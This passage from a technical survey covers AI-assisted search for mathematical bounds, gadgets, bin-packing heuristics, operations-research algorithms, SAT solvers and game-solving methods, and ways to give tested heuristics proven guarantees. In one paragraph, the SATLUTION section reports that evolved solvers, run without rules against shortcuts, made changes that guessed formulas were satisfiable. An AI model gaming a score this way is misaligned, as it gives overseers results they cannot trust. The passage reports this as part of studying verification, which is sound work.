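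All these exponents are far above the best general bounds, which come from a more powerful lifting theorem. The theorem turns the search for a bound into an optimization problem with finitely many unknowns, and any numbers that satisfy the constraints prove a bound. By 2025 this method had reached 2.371339. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that looks for such numbers, with each run taking about five hours on one graphics processor. To make the result exact, the paper rounds the numbers to fractions and replaces every logarithm with a fraction that errs in the direction that keeps the bound valid. In October 2026 *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound again, to 2.37115924. OpenAI's proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 superseded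 these refinements, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) reaches the same bound with an explicit algorithm. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI has since released a preprint that gives 9/4 as the exact value, with a partly machine-checked proof.

### Cap sets of every length

A *cap set* is a set of vectors, like FunSearch's 512, in which no three different members add up to zero. The simplest lifting theorem for cap sets is that the product of two cap sets is also a cap set. The product contains every vector formed by a member of the first set followed by a member of the second. If three vectors in the product add up to zero, so do their first parts, which must then all be the same because they come from a cap set. The same is true of their second parts, so the three vectors are identical.

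Taking the product of *k* copies of a cap set of *s* vectors of length *d* gives a cap set of *s*ᵏ vectors of length *kd*. The size of the largest cap set in length *n* therefore grows at least like (*s*^(1/*d*))ⁿ. FunSearch's set of 512 vectors of length 8 gives a growth rate of 512^(1/8), about 2.181. But a much older set of 112 vectors of length 6 gives 112^(1/6), about 2.196, so the record for length 8 doesn't improve the bound for long vectors.

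FunSearch improved that bound with another finite object, using a lifting theorem that Edel had already developed for such objects. The construction uses three sets of six-digit vectors, with 12, 112 and 112 members. A pattern of *m* symbols specifies which set fills each block of six digits, with 0 standing for the small set. An *admissible set* is a collection of patterns that differ from one another in ways that guarantee their vectors together form a cap set. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes how Edel's method applies admissible sets recursively, which gave a growth rate of 2.2173 in 2004. Tyrrell reached 2.2180 with a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints. FunSearch then found an admissible set of 3,003 patterns, one for every way to place 10 nonzero symbols among 15, which gives 2.2194.

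Larger admissible sets have brought smaller gains. *X-evolve* (2025) reports a growth rate of 2.2202 from a FunSearch set of 237,984 patterns and 2.2203 from its own set of 1,270,863. The lifting theorem limits these gains. A pattern with *w* nonzero symbols yields 112ʷ × 12^(*m*−*w*) vectors. Even with a pattern for every placement of those symbols, the total is only one term in the expansion of (112 + 12)ᵐ, so the growth rate from these six-digit sets can't exceed 124^(1/6), about 2.233. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022), Tyrrell expected no significant improvement from computer searches for more admissible sets.

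Holden (2026) proved a lifting theorem that yields the 512-vector set in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*. The theorem starts from a cap set that stays the same when one swaps 1 and 2 in two chosen positions. If the set has *s* vectors, and *c* of them have zeros in both positions, one can replace the two digits with four and get a cap set of 4(*s* + *c*) vectors. For the old set of 112 vectors, *c* is 16, which gives 4 × 128 = 512. Holden showed that the result is FunSearch's set, apart from a change of coordinates. The theorem also turns a known set of 236 vectors of length 7, with *c* = 40, into a set of 1,104 vectors of length 9, where the previous record was 1,082. Repeating the construction gives cap sets of unlimited length, but the bound is weak because in the long run each extra pair of digits multiplies their size by only about four, a growth rate of 2.

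### Gadgets that limit every efficient algorithm

Researchers can also use small objects to prove that no efficient algorithm has a guarantee better than a certain value, such as 3/2 for bin packing. These proofs translate a problem known to be hard into a new one, in which a small piece called a *gadget* replaces each condition of the old problem.

In a classic example, the old problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", and the new problem allows at most two variables per clause. The aim in both is to set the variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. The gadget adds a variable z and replaces the clause with ten shorter ones:

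- x₁; x₂; x₃; z
- not x₁ or not x₂; not x₁ or not x₃; not x₂ or not x₃
- x₁ or not z; x₂ or not z; x₃ or not z

| How many of x₁, x₂, x₃ are true | Clauses that hold if z is false | Clauses that hold if z is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the original clause holds, the right choice of z makes seven of the ten hold. Otherwise, at most six can. Checking this small table is enough to verify the gadget. The lifting step gives each clause in a list of *N* its own copy of the gadget, with its own z. If all the original clauses can hold at once, then 7*N* of the new ones can. If at most 7/8 of the original clauses can hold at once, then at most 7 × (7/8)*N* + 6 × (1/8)*N* = 6.875*N* of the new ones can. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these two cases, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. So, under the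 same assumption, no efficient algorithm for the new problem can guarantee more than 6.875/7, or 55/56, of the optimum.

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to look for better gadgets. MAX-*k*-CUT is the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into *k* groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. The metric travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, where a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The limits below all assume that P is not NP.

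| Problem | Best guarantee of an efficient algorithm | Earlier limit | Limit from AlphaEvolve's gadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-3-CUT | 0.836 of the optimum | 0.941 | 0.9649 |
| MAX-4-CUT | 0.857 of the optimum | 0.9883 | 0.987 |
| Travelling salesman | just under 1.5 times the optimum | 117/116 | 111/110 |

The results for MAX-4-CUT and the travelling salesman problem were records. For MAX-3-CUT, the new gadget beat earlier gadget-based results, but a specially designed proof had already given the stronger limit of 0.941. For all three problems, the gap between the limit and the best algorithm remains wide.

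For the cut problems, Nagda and colleagues wrote a general proof that left the gadget unspecified, and scored each candidate gadget by the limit the proof gave with it. The travelling salesman problem took more work by hand, because earlier proofs had analysed the gadget together with everything around it and the researchers first had to separate the two. In the new gadget, a tour has length 10 if the condition the gadget encodes holds and at least 11 if not, compared with 13 and 14 before, so the difference of one is a larger fraction of the total.

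Brute force scores a cut gadget exactly by trying every way to assign its nodes to groups. The MAX-4-CUT gadget has 19 nodes, so there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, assignments. Nagda and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve rewrite the checker that does this scoring, which made it about 10,000 times faster, partly by skipping sets of assignments that couldn't change the answer. To reject fast but incorrect checkers, they compared each checker's answers with known ones on a varied set of test networks and had a second language model judge the code. Either test alone let wrong checkers through. For networks too large for brute force, they used answers from earlier checkers that had passed.

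These tests couldn't prove the fast checker correct, and people also inspected the final versions. The theorems don't depend on the fast checker, because Nagda and colleagues rechecked the final gadgets with a simple program that tries every assignment. A mistake in the fast checker could have wasted search time, but it couldn't have produced a false theorem.

### Where there is nothing to lift

A fast, exact check doesn't ensure that the search will succeed. Nagda and colleagues also looked for a Hadamard matrix of size 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nobody knows whether one exists, but checking a candidate only requires comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows. AlphaEvolve didn't find one, and it also failed to reproduce the known matrix of size 428, whose construction is available online.

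In other cases the lifting step is uncertain. Nagda and colleagues studied random networks in which every node has four links. They asked how low an upper limit an efficient algorithm can reliably prove on the largest share of links that can run between two groups when the nodes are split. AlphaEvolve found a network which implies that this limit can't go below 0.911, up from 0.875. The team separately proved that an algorithm can reach 0.916. Anyone can check the network, but applying it to random networks relies on a conjecture by Kunisky and Yu, so the 0.911 figure holds only if the conjecture is true.

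Most heuristics don't have even a conjecture of this kind. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which used FunSearch on a problem about permutations, notes that programs evolved for fixed instances tend not to work well on others. In bin packing, good results on short lists don't always carry over even when the lists are joined. First-fit packs the lists 4, 4 and 6, 6 optimally when they are separate, but not the joined list 4, 4, 6, 6 from the first bin-packing example.

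## Heuristics found by search and how well they hold up

Test scores are the only evidence of how well most heuristics work, so it matters whether a gain persists on inputs the search never used. The most closely examined case is online bin packing, where two other groups have since analyzed FunSearch's rules in detail.

### FunSearch's bin-packing rules

FunSearch evolved one of its rules on 20 lists of 120 items, with bins of capacity 150 and whole-number sizes drawn evenly from 20 to 100. The best `priority` function it found for the skeleton shown earlier, slightly shortened, is a list of cases:

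```
def priority(item, room):
    left = room - item
    if left <= 2:  return 4
    if left <= 3:  return 3
    if left <= 5:  return 2
    if left <= 7:  return 1
    if left <= 21: return a value between 0.9 and 0.98
    return 0.99
```

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and the two open bins have 70 and 95 units of room. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves 10 units, which are wasted because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule scores the first bin 0.95 and the second 0.99, so it puts the item in the second. The first bin stays available for an item of size 63 to 70, which would fill it almost exactly. An empty bin also scores 0.99, so the rule opens a new bin rather than leave between 8 and 21 units in an old one.

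FunSearch evolved a second rule on five lists of 5,000 items, with bins of capacity 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve that here puts most sizes around 40. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared both rules with best fit on new lists of the same kinds. It measured the excess, the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound (the total size of the items divided by the capacity).

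| Test lists | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Even sizes, 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even sizes, 250 items | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Even sizes, 500 items | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even sizes, 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull sizes, 1,000 items | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Weibull sizes, 5,000 items | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Weibull sizes, 10,000 items | 4.00% | 0.37% |

These gains grow with the length of the list but reverse on short lists. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) ran the first rule on 1,000 random lists and found that it used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit when the lists had 500 items, but more bins when they had fewer than 90. The rule keeps bins open for items that would fit them well, and in a short list many of those items never arrive.

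A change in the item sizes is the larger problem. Sim and colleagues ran ten rules on 6,064 lists from 12 published collections. Five were standard rules such as best fit and first fit, three came from FunSearch, and two came from a later system called Evolution of Heuristics. Best fit had the lowest average excess over the lower bound on the number of bins, and it won 10 of the 12 collections. Evolved rules won the other two, including the only Weibull collection, which went to a rule evolved on Weibull sizes. FunSearch's first rule came second overall without winning any collection outright. Its Weibull rule came last on all 12, with an average excess of 113%, compared with 5.85% for best fit.

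Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the evolved rules, which changed their average excess by 2.5% at most, and concluded that no amount of tuning could make up for such specialized rules. But they retuned on the same kind of lists the search had used, so their result is weak evidence about whether the same rules with other numbers would work on other kinds of lists.

Herrmann and Pallez's results suggest that it often would. They noticed that the values between 0.9 and 0.98 in the first rule never win, since an empty bin always scores 0.99. The long list of cases therefore comes down to two thresholds, *a* and *b*:

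1. Put the item in the fullest bin that it would leave with at most *a* units of room.
2. If there is none, use first fit, or a similar simple rule, among the bins that it would leave with at least *b* units.
3. If there is none of those either, open a new bin.

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the even sizes. The Weibull rule was much harder to understand, because its last line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could explain it only by watching which bins it chose, and found that it did roughly the same thing. A two-threshold rule beat it by 0.12% on the Weibull distribution. Finding good thresholds takes a few minutes on a laptop, while a FunSearch run costs an estimated $800 to $1,400.

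The two-threshold rules also beat the evolved rules on other distributions, but the comparison was uneven because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution and left the evolved rules unchanged. They also concede that it may have helped them to know that something better than best fit existed, which FunSearch had shown on distributions that nobody seems to have studied before.

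All of these rules can perform badly in the worst case. Herrmann and Pallez point out that lists of small items can make a two-threshold rule use *c*/(*c* − *b*) times the optimal number of bins, where *c* is the capacity. For *c* = 150 and *b* = 24 that is about 1.19, but a list of only 65s is much worse. Two 65s would leave 20 units in a bin, a gap that both FunSearch's rule and the two-threshold rule avoid, so they put every item in its own bin. However long the list is, they use twice as many bins as best fit, which is optimal here. The size 65 is well inside the range that the search used, but a random list practically never consists of 65s alone.

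### One prompt instead of a search

By 2026, a single request to a strong model could produce heuristics that compete with specialized methods. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested this in three areas of operations research (OR), the mathematics of running things like warehouses and factories:

- **Inventory control:** how much to order when deliveries take several periods and customers who find an empty shelf leave.
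- **Queueing:** which of several queues each server should work on next.
- **Assortment:** which products to offer, given that a cheap product can draw buyers away from an expensive one.

Baek used the models in two ways. At level 1, the model received one problem instance with all its numbers and returned a solution. At level 2, it received only a description of the problem class and rough ranges for the numbers, and returned an algorithm for the whole class. The prompt described the problem, the required output and the computing limits, but didn't name any known method, and Baek didn't tune it. For inventory and queueing, the model could run Python code for up to an hour in total while working on its answer. Once written, a level-2 algorithm could not be changed, had about 30 seconds to run on each instance, and could not call a language model.

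The test instances came from recent papers that compared neural networks with classical methods. For each instance, Baek used the best result of any method in those papers as the baseline, including the exact optimum where a computer can find it. This baseline is demanding because no single older method was best on every instance. The table shows the average improvement over it by the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in percent of cost or revenue.

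| Problem | Instances | Best existing method | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, fixed delivery time | 19 | exact optimum for 6, tuned rules for the rest | +1.32 | +1.27 |
| Inventory, random delivery time | 7 | tuned rule | +1.55 | +0.60 |
| Inventory, two suppliers | 6 | exact optimum | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Inventory, one warehouse and ten stores | 2 | tuned rule | +22.78 | +11.21 |
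| Queueing, two kinds of small network | 7 | exact optimum | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Queueing, jobs that return to the same server | 6 | neural network trained for each instance | +5.50 | +5.00 |
| Assortment, three models of customer choice | 3,393 | several heuristics and solvers | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Baek tried level 1 on only 156 of the assortment instances, since each one needs its own request. A single level-2 algorithm did nearly as well as separate solutions in most classes, and using it takes far less computation. The algorithm for fixed delivery times took about ten minutes to write and then three seconds per instance to adjust itself. An earlier neural-network method needed about 24 processor-hours to try one setting on one instance, and its tuning procedure tried about 250 settings.

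The inventory algorithm is short enough to explain. It estimates how much stock will be left when a new order arrives, as a mean *m* and a variance *v*, and then orders

*T* − *m* − γ√*v*,

rounded to a whole number and limited to what the supplier allows. It finds the target *T* and the coefficient γ by simulation for each instance. In Baek's refits γ was negative in all 19 settings, so the rule orders more when future stock is less certain. With γ = 0 the rule is a published method called projected inventory-level control, which the benchmark papers had not tested. Baek fitted both versions separately and found that the new term lowers costs by 0.447% on average. Much of the model's advantage over the benchmark therefore probably comes from an existing method that the benchmark had left out.

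The algorithm for jobs that return to the same server had a similar origin. It gives each queue a score that rises with the queue's length and falls with the length of the queue it feeds. Dai and Lin published a family of such rules in 2005, and after the same tuning their rules performed almost exactly as well as the model's. Choosing a suitable old method and tuning it is useful, but neither case contains a major new idea, as Baek says.

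The level-2 algorithms mostly held up on new inputs. The inventory algorithms from GPT-5.6 Sol beat the best tuned rule on every new instance that Baek made by changing the demand, penalties and delivery times. This makes it less likely that the model had memorized answers from the published benchmarks. The assortment results are weaker evidence. In one of the three assortment benchmarks, with 628 instances, the products are of only two types apart from their prices, so a short enumeration finds the optimum. Baek generated new instances without this shortcut, and the algorithms from all four models matched the best known revenue on them. However, a simple greedy search also solves these instances.

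Repeating the same requests ten times produced 100 programs, of which 3 were defective and most of the others performed about as well as the first. On the networks with returning jobs, the ten algorithms beat the neural network by 1.4% to 5.0% on average, and the main results report the highest figure. When the model could not run code while writing, it still produced good inventory and assortment algorithms, but its algorithm for the networks with returning jobs cost 2.4% more than the neural network.

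Results got worse when the problem class was too broad. Baek also asked GPT-5.6 Sol for one algorithm for all queueing networks with up to 7 servers and 21 queues, and it returned a sensible-looking general rule. On networks where jobs return to a server, the rule came within 10% of the neural network. On the small networks, where good rules depend on the particular layout, its costs were 2.8% to 98.2% above the optimum.

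The four models Baek tested came out within eight months of each other. The queueing results show that they differ most at level 2. Each number is the average difference in cost from the comparison method.

| Model and release | Criss-cross network, against optimum | N-shaped network, against optimum | Returning jobs, against neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | +8.4% | unstable | +5.8% |
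| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | +3.8% | +0.3% | +2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 0.0% | +1.4% | +0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −5.0% |

"Unstable" means that the queues under GPT-5.1's rule never reach a steady state. At level 1, even GPT-5.1 stayed within 1% of the optimum on the criss-cross networks and beat the neural network by 1.4%, so the newer models improved most at writing code for instances they couldn't see.

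Baek proves no guarantee for any of these algorithms. The capped base-stock rule, one of the older ordering rules they beat, is guaranteed to cost at most 2.33 times the optimum with the right settings.

### Solvers with checked answers

A SAT solver decides whether a list of clauses, like those in the gadget example, can all hold at once. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that evolves a complete solver with tens of thousands of lines of code instead of a single function. It started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 rounds, language models planned and wrote changes, and the new solver ran on that competition's 400 problems.

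Unlike a bin-packing rule, a SAT solver can certify its answers. For a satisfiable formula, it gives values for the variables that satisfy every clause, and for an unsatisfiable one, it writes a proof that a separate program checks. SATLUTION discarded any version that failed these checks, so it needed a score only to judge speed. Its written rules against shortcuts made a large difference. In an early trial of 20 rounds without them, 7 rounds failed, 8 made the solver much slower, and some changes made it guess that a problem was satisfiable.

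The test used the 400 problems of the 2025 competition, 184 of which were newly submitted that year. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, SATLUTION's three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. The competition's winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. (They solved 327 and 321 in the official run, on other hardware, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* by Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025).) Some of the margin may come from picking the best three of many evolved solvers, but even the third-best solved 13 more problems than the runner-up.

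The 2025 winner that SATLUTION beat was already partly the work of AI, although Yu and colleagues call it human-designed. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that they built it by having three language models analyse, plan and write changes to an existing solver, Kissat, mainly to one function. The choice of opponent matters as much here as in bin packing. *AutoSAT*, an earlier system that evolved only a solver's heuristics, outperformed the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but beat Kissat on only 4.

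Google put AlphaEvolve's rule to use in its data centres, which was a tougher test than any benchmark. The rule decides which machine should run a new job. A bad choice can use up a machine's memory while many of its processors stay idle, and no other job can then use them. According to Novikov and colleagues, the evolved rule adds four numbers for each machine: the share of its free processors that the job needs, the share of its free memory that the job needs, and the two ratios between those shares. The machine with the lowest total gets the job. If the job needs a quarter of a machine's free processors and a quarter of its free memory, the machine scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. If it needs half the processors and an eighth of the memory, the machine scores 0.5 + 0.125 + 4 + 0.25 = 4.875. The rule thus favours machines whose free processors and memory the job would fill evenly.

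Google's scheduler rules out every machine that can't run a job before the rule found by search scores the rest, so a poor score can waste capacity but can't produce an invalid placement. The rule beat the one in production on simulated workloads that the search hadn't used. After Google introduced it throughout its data centres, measurements showed that it recovers 0.7% of their computing resources on average. The gain is well supported for Google's mix of jobs, but these results don't show how the rule would perform on other mixes.

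### Evolved methods for solving games

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to improve two methods for finding equilibria in games with hidden information, such as small versions of poker. They judged each method by the *exploitability* of the strategies it found, which is the most each player could gain by switching strategy alone, averaged over the players. They computed it exactly by going through every possible course of the game, so the result is a guarantee for that game only. If the strategies in a three-player game have an exploitability of 0.001, no player can gain more than 0.003 by switching.

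The first method, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), repeatedly plays a game against itself. At every decision it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done, and in the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. It outputs the average of the strategies from all rounds. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the method adds up regrets, chooses actions and averages strategies. It scored each program on four games after 1,000 rounds, and the researchers then tested the winner on fourteen others. The evolved method ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 15, against baselines including several improved versions of CFR.

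The researchers then removed its parts one by one. The table shows how many times higher the exploitability typically became.

| Part removed | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking how much the regrets fluctuate | 7 | 1.07 |
| Extra weight on the newest regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Predicting the next regret | 11 million | 8 |
| Fast discounting of negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| Leaving the first 500 rounds out of the average | 180,000 | 100 |

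The first two parts helped mostly on the games used in the search. A simplified method without them was about six times as exploitable on those games but about a quarter less exploitable on the test games. The researchers used the test games to decide which parts to drop, so the improvement there isn't entirely independent evidence. They also ran the search only once.

Zinkevich and colleagues introduced CFR in 2007 and proved that, in any two-player zero-sum game, its exploitability after *T* rounds is at most a constant divided by √*T*. This theorem doesn't cover the evolved method, and it doesn't cover CFR either in the three- and four-player poker games used in the tests. The two-player proof needs the average over all rounds, but the evolved method leaves out the first 500. That change alone wouldn't prevent convergence, because the missing rounds add at most 500 times the range of payoffs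 to a player's total regret, and this shrinks towards zero when divided by the *T* − 500 remaining rounds. But after 1,000 rounds, when the evaluator scored the method, the extra term equals the whole range of payoffs, so the bound is useless. The evolved method also changes how regrets are discounted and converted into actions. Li, Schultz and colleagues say that they have experimental support for this combination but no proof that it converges.

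The second method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing set of strategies for each player. It repeatedly computes a good mixture over each set and adds the best reply to the opponents' mixtures. AlphaEvolve rewrote the step that computes the mixtures. The evolved version and a simplified one that the researchers derived from it both ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12. Both also beat every baseline on many randomly generated games.

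The simplified version loses the usual regret guarantee because it compares each strategy's payoff with the plain average over the set, instead of with what the player currently earns. Suppose a set has three strategies that earn 1, 0.9 and 0 whatever the opponent does. Their average is 0.633, so each round adds 0.367 to the first strategy's regret and 0.267 to the second's. The method therefore always plays the first with probability 0.58 and the second with probability 0.42. The player earns 0.958 per round instead of the possible 1, and the average regret stays at 0.042. Under the usual calculation, the second strategy's total regret soon turns negative and the player drops it.

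So the old theorem is false for this step. That may matter little in practice, because PSRO adds only best replies to its sets and a second-best strategy like this one may rarely get in. The good scores on the 18 games and the random ones suggest this, but they don't prove it.

### Which gains survived

The heuristics found for inventory control, job scheduling, SAT solving and game solving kept their gains on inputs that weren't used in the search. In most of these cases the new inputs were fairly similar to the old ones. The jobs Google schedules are similar from one month to the next, and the fourteen test games include several larger versions of the four training games. In assortment problems and small queueing networks there was little to gain, because the older methods were already optimal or close to it.

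FunSearch's bin-packing rule uses the numbers 7 and 21 on every list, and these make sense for bins of capacity 150 and items of at least 20. The inventory algorithm instead runs a procedure to choose its numbers for each new instance. This probably explains many of the other differences between the two. Herrmann and Pallez got much the same benefit by choosing new thresholds for each distribution. Evolved SAT solvers also adjust some of their choices while they run.

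Adjusting a rule's numbers helps only if the rule has the right form for the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's general queueing algorithm received the exact layout and speeds of every network, but its cost on the N-shaped network was still almost twice the optimum.

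## Attaching a guarantee to a heuristic that was only tested

A heuristic that has only been tested can still get a guarantee if people limit in advance what it can do or check its results afterwards. Some of these methods give a loose bound for every input, while others give a tighter bound for a single input or for an average.

### Limiting what the model can write

First-fit opens a new bin only when an item fits in none of the open ones. The earlier proof that it uses at most twice the optimal number of bins relies on no other property of first-fit, so the same bound holds for every rule that does this, however the rule chooses among the bins that have room.

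As with first-fit, any two bins of such a rule together hold more than one bin's capacity. Imagine all *k* bins in a circle and add up the contents of each neighbouring pair. The *k* pairs add up to more than *k* capacities. This counts every bin twice, so the items fill more than *k*/2 bins. The optimum is therefore larger than *k*/2, and *k* is at most twice the optimum minus one. (If the rule opens only one bin, that is already optimal.)

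A small change to FunSearch's skeleton, offering an empty bin only when no open bin has room, would give this guarantee to every `priority` function a model could write. No bound much below 2 would hold for all of these functions, because one of them always picks the emptiest bin. With bins of capacity 100 and the list 50, 1, 50, 1 and so on, with a hundred of each size, that function uses 100 bins where 51 are enough. Each 1 goes into the newest bin and leaves 49 units, so the next 50 needs another bin.

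FunSearch's skeleton always offers an empty bin alongside the partly filled ones. The evolved rule for bins of capacity 150 relies on this option to avoid leaving small gaps, so restricting when it can open a new bin would remove part of what the search discovered.

The same argument still gives the evolved rule a guarantee of its own. The rule passes over an open bin with enough room only if the item would leave at most 21 units free there. Any two of its bins therefore hold at least 150 − 21 = 129 units together. Arranging the bins in a circle and adding up the contents of each neighbouring pair shows that the rule never uses more than 2 × 150/129, or about 2.33, times the optimal number of bins. For a capacity *c* and a largest avoided gap *b*, the bound is 2*c*/(*c* − *b*).

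A list of six 20s followed by twelve 65s comes close to this bound. The rule puts the 20s into one bin, which leaves 30 units, too little for a 65. It then gives every 65 its own bin, because a second one would leave 20 units. This uses 13 bins, but six would be enough, each holding two 65s and a 20. The rule's worst-case ratio at capacity 150 is therefore between 2.17 and 2.33. First-fit's ratio is 1.7, although the evolved rule beat first-fit in all of FunSearch's own tests at this capacity.

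This kind of proof works only if someone can tell from the rule when it opens a new bin, which Herrmann and Pallez couldn't do for FunSearch's Weibull rule.

Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026), in *From Intents to Algorithms*, restrict evolved rules in a similar way for the transport networks of telecom operators. Each request in their system, VERA-TN, specifies a bandwidth between two points, a maximum delay and a priority. Code that the search can't change lists up to four routes for each request and removes those that are too slow. The evolved part supplies only two scores, one to order the requests and one to rank the routes. The fixed code then goes through the requests in that order and gives each one the best-ranked route that has enough free capacity on every link. If no route qualifies, it rejects the request.

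Ojaghi and colleagues prove that the result always respects the capacities and delay limits, whatever the two scores are. In their proof, the network starts within these limits, and the fixed code checks every link before it commits a request, so the network is still within them after each step.

This theorem doesn't guarantee quality. Suppose a link has room for only one of two requests, with priorities 1 and 10. A bad ordering score serves the request with priority 1 and rejects the other, and the theorem still holds. The bin-packing restriction does guarantee some quality, because it forces the bins to be more than half full on average, which limits how far the result can be from the optimum. In VERA-TN, people have to measure the quality. One evolved rule scored 0.974 on average with one route per request but 0.934 with sixteen, because the search had tuned it with four and it made poor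 use of the extra routes.

The released experiments used no language model. Each candidate was a list of ten numbers that set the weights in fixed formulas. On 150 new cases, the evolved rule reached 95.8% of the optimal total priority on average. Random search with the same budget reached 95.2%, and a simple rule that serves high priorities first reached 94.0%. These results support the restriction, which also held in all 1,536 runs on real network layouts, but they don't show that a language model would find better rules.

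### Running a proved algorithm as well

Another way to protect against a bad heuristic is to run an algorithm with a proved guarantee on the same input and keep the better of the two answers. For bin packing with the whole list known in advance, combining the heuristic with first-fit decreasing never uses more than 3/2 times the optimal number of bins, however badly the heuristic performs. For bimatrix games, one can run any heuristic alongside Li and Li's algorithm and keep the pair of strategies whose maximum regret is lower. The result is at worst a 0.30954-approximate equilibrium, plus the small error that their algorithm allows.

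This works because a computer can compare the two answers exactly by counting bins or computing regrets. It takes the combined running time of both programs, and the heuristic needs a time limit because a model-written program may never finish. The guarantee is no better than that of the proved algorithm, so the heuristic can improve only typical results.

Running a tested heuristic alongside one with a guarantee and keeping the better result fails for online problems, because the algorithm has only one set of bins and must place each item before the next arrives. After twelve items of size 65, FunSearch's rule has twelve open bins, while best fit would have six. Simulating both rules would show that best fit was better, but the twelve bins would already be in use.

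An online algorithm can instead limit how many bins the heuristic opens early, that is, while an open bin still has room for the item:

```
for item in items:
    options = open bins with room for the item
    needed = total size so far, including this item, divided by
             the capacity and rounded up
    if there are no options, or bins used + 1 <= 2 * needed:
        add one new bin to the options
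    put the item into the option with the highest priority
```

Any packing of the items so far uses at least `needed` bins. Let *A* be the total size, measured in bins, of the items packed by the moment just after the last early opening. At that point the rule has at most 2 × `needed` bins, which is less than 2*A* + 2. It opens every later bin only because an item fits nowhere. If *B* is the total size of the items in those later bins, there are at most 2*B* + 1 of them, by the circle argument. The rule therefore uses fewer than 2(*A* + *B*) + 3 bins in total. Since the optimum is at least *A* + *B* and bin counts are whole numbers, the rule uses at most twice the optimum plus two.

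This bound holds for any `priority` function, including the Weibull rule that averaged more than twice the lower bound on other collections of lists. On a list where every item has size 65, the limit first takes effect at the ninth item, which has to share a bin. The limit should rarely take effect on the lists where evolved rules do well, since those rules stay within a few percent of the lower bound there.

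### Certifying each answer

A lower bound on the optimum for one input gives a guarantee for the heuristic's answer to that input. In the example with six 20s and twelve 65s, the items' total size equals the capacity of six bins, so any packing needs at least six. The evolved rule used 13, so its answer is at most 13/6, or about 2.17, times the optimum. Anyone can calculate this bound without knowing how the rule works. If the ratio is too high, they can try another algorithm.

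Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared their bin-packing rules with a sharper lower bound, L2, which also reflects that two items larger than half a bin can't share one. For example, ten items of size 80 need ten bins of capacity 150, although their total size would fit into six. On Weibull lists of 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than L2, while best fit used 3.79% more. Even an algorithm that saw the whole list in advance could therefore save at most about 0.03% of the bins. This limit is proved, but only for those lists.

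A certificate may be poor because the lower bound is weak. For example, ten items of size 60 need five bins of capacity 150, because only two fit in each. Their total size equals the capacity of four bins, and the L2 bound is also four. The certificate therefore shows only that an optimal five-bin packing is within 25% of the optimum.

An exact solver removes this uncertainty but takes more computation. Ojaghi and colleagues ran one on each of their 150 test cases and counted a result as the optimum only if the solver reported that no gap remained. The evolved rule matched the optimum in 50 cases. People who have time to solve every input exactly don't need the heuristic, so such a certificate is mostly useful for testing it. A solver that runs out of time usually still returns a bound on the optimum, which is enough for a weaker certificate.

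When a SAT solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, its certificate is a list of new clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones, ending in a contradiction. For example, the clauses "x or y" and "x or not y" imply x, whether y is true or false, which contradicts the clause "not x". Real proofs can have millions of steps, but a simple program can check them one at a time.

Such a proof can also show that a packing is optimal. For example, if one translates the statement "these items fit into 12 bins" into clauses and a solver proves that the clauses can't all be true, then a packing with 13 bins is optimal.

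The certificate covers the answer but not the time the solver takes to find it. SATLUTION's evolved solvers give checked answers, but there may be formulas on which they run for years, and some formulas have no short proof of this kind. Certificates also come too late for an online packing algorithm, which can't repack the items even if a certificate shows that the packing is poor.

### Bounding the average by sampling

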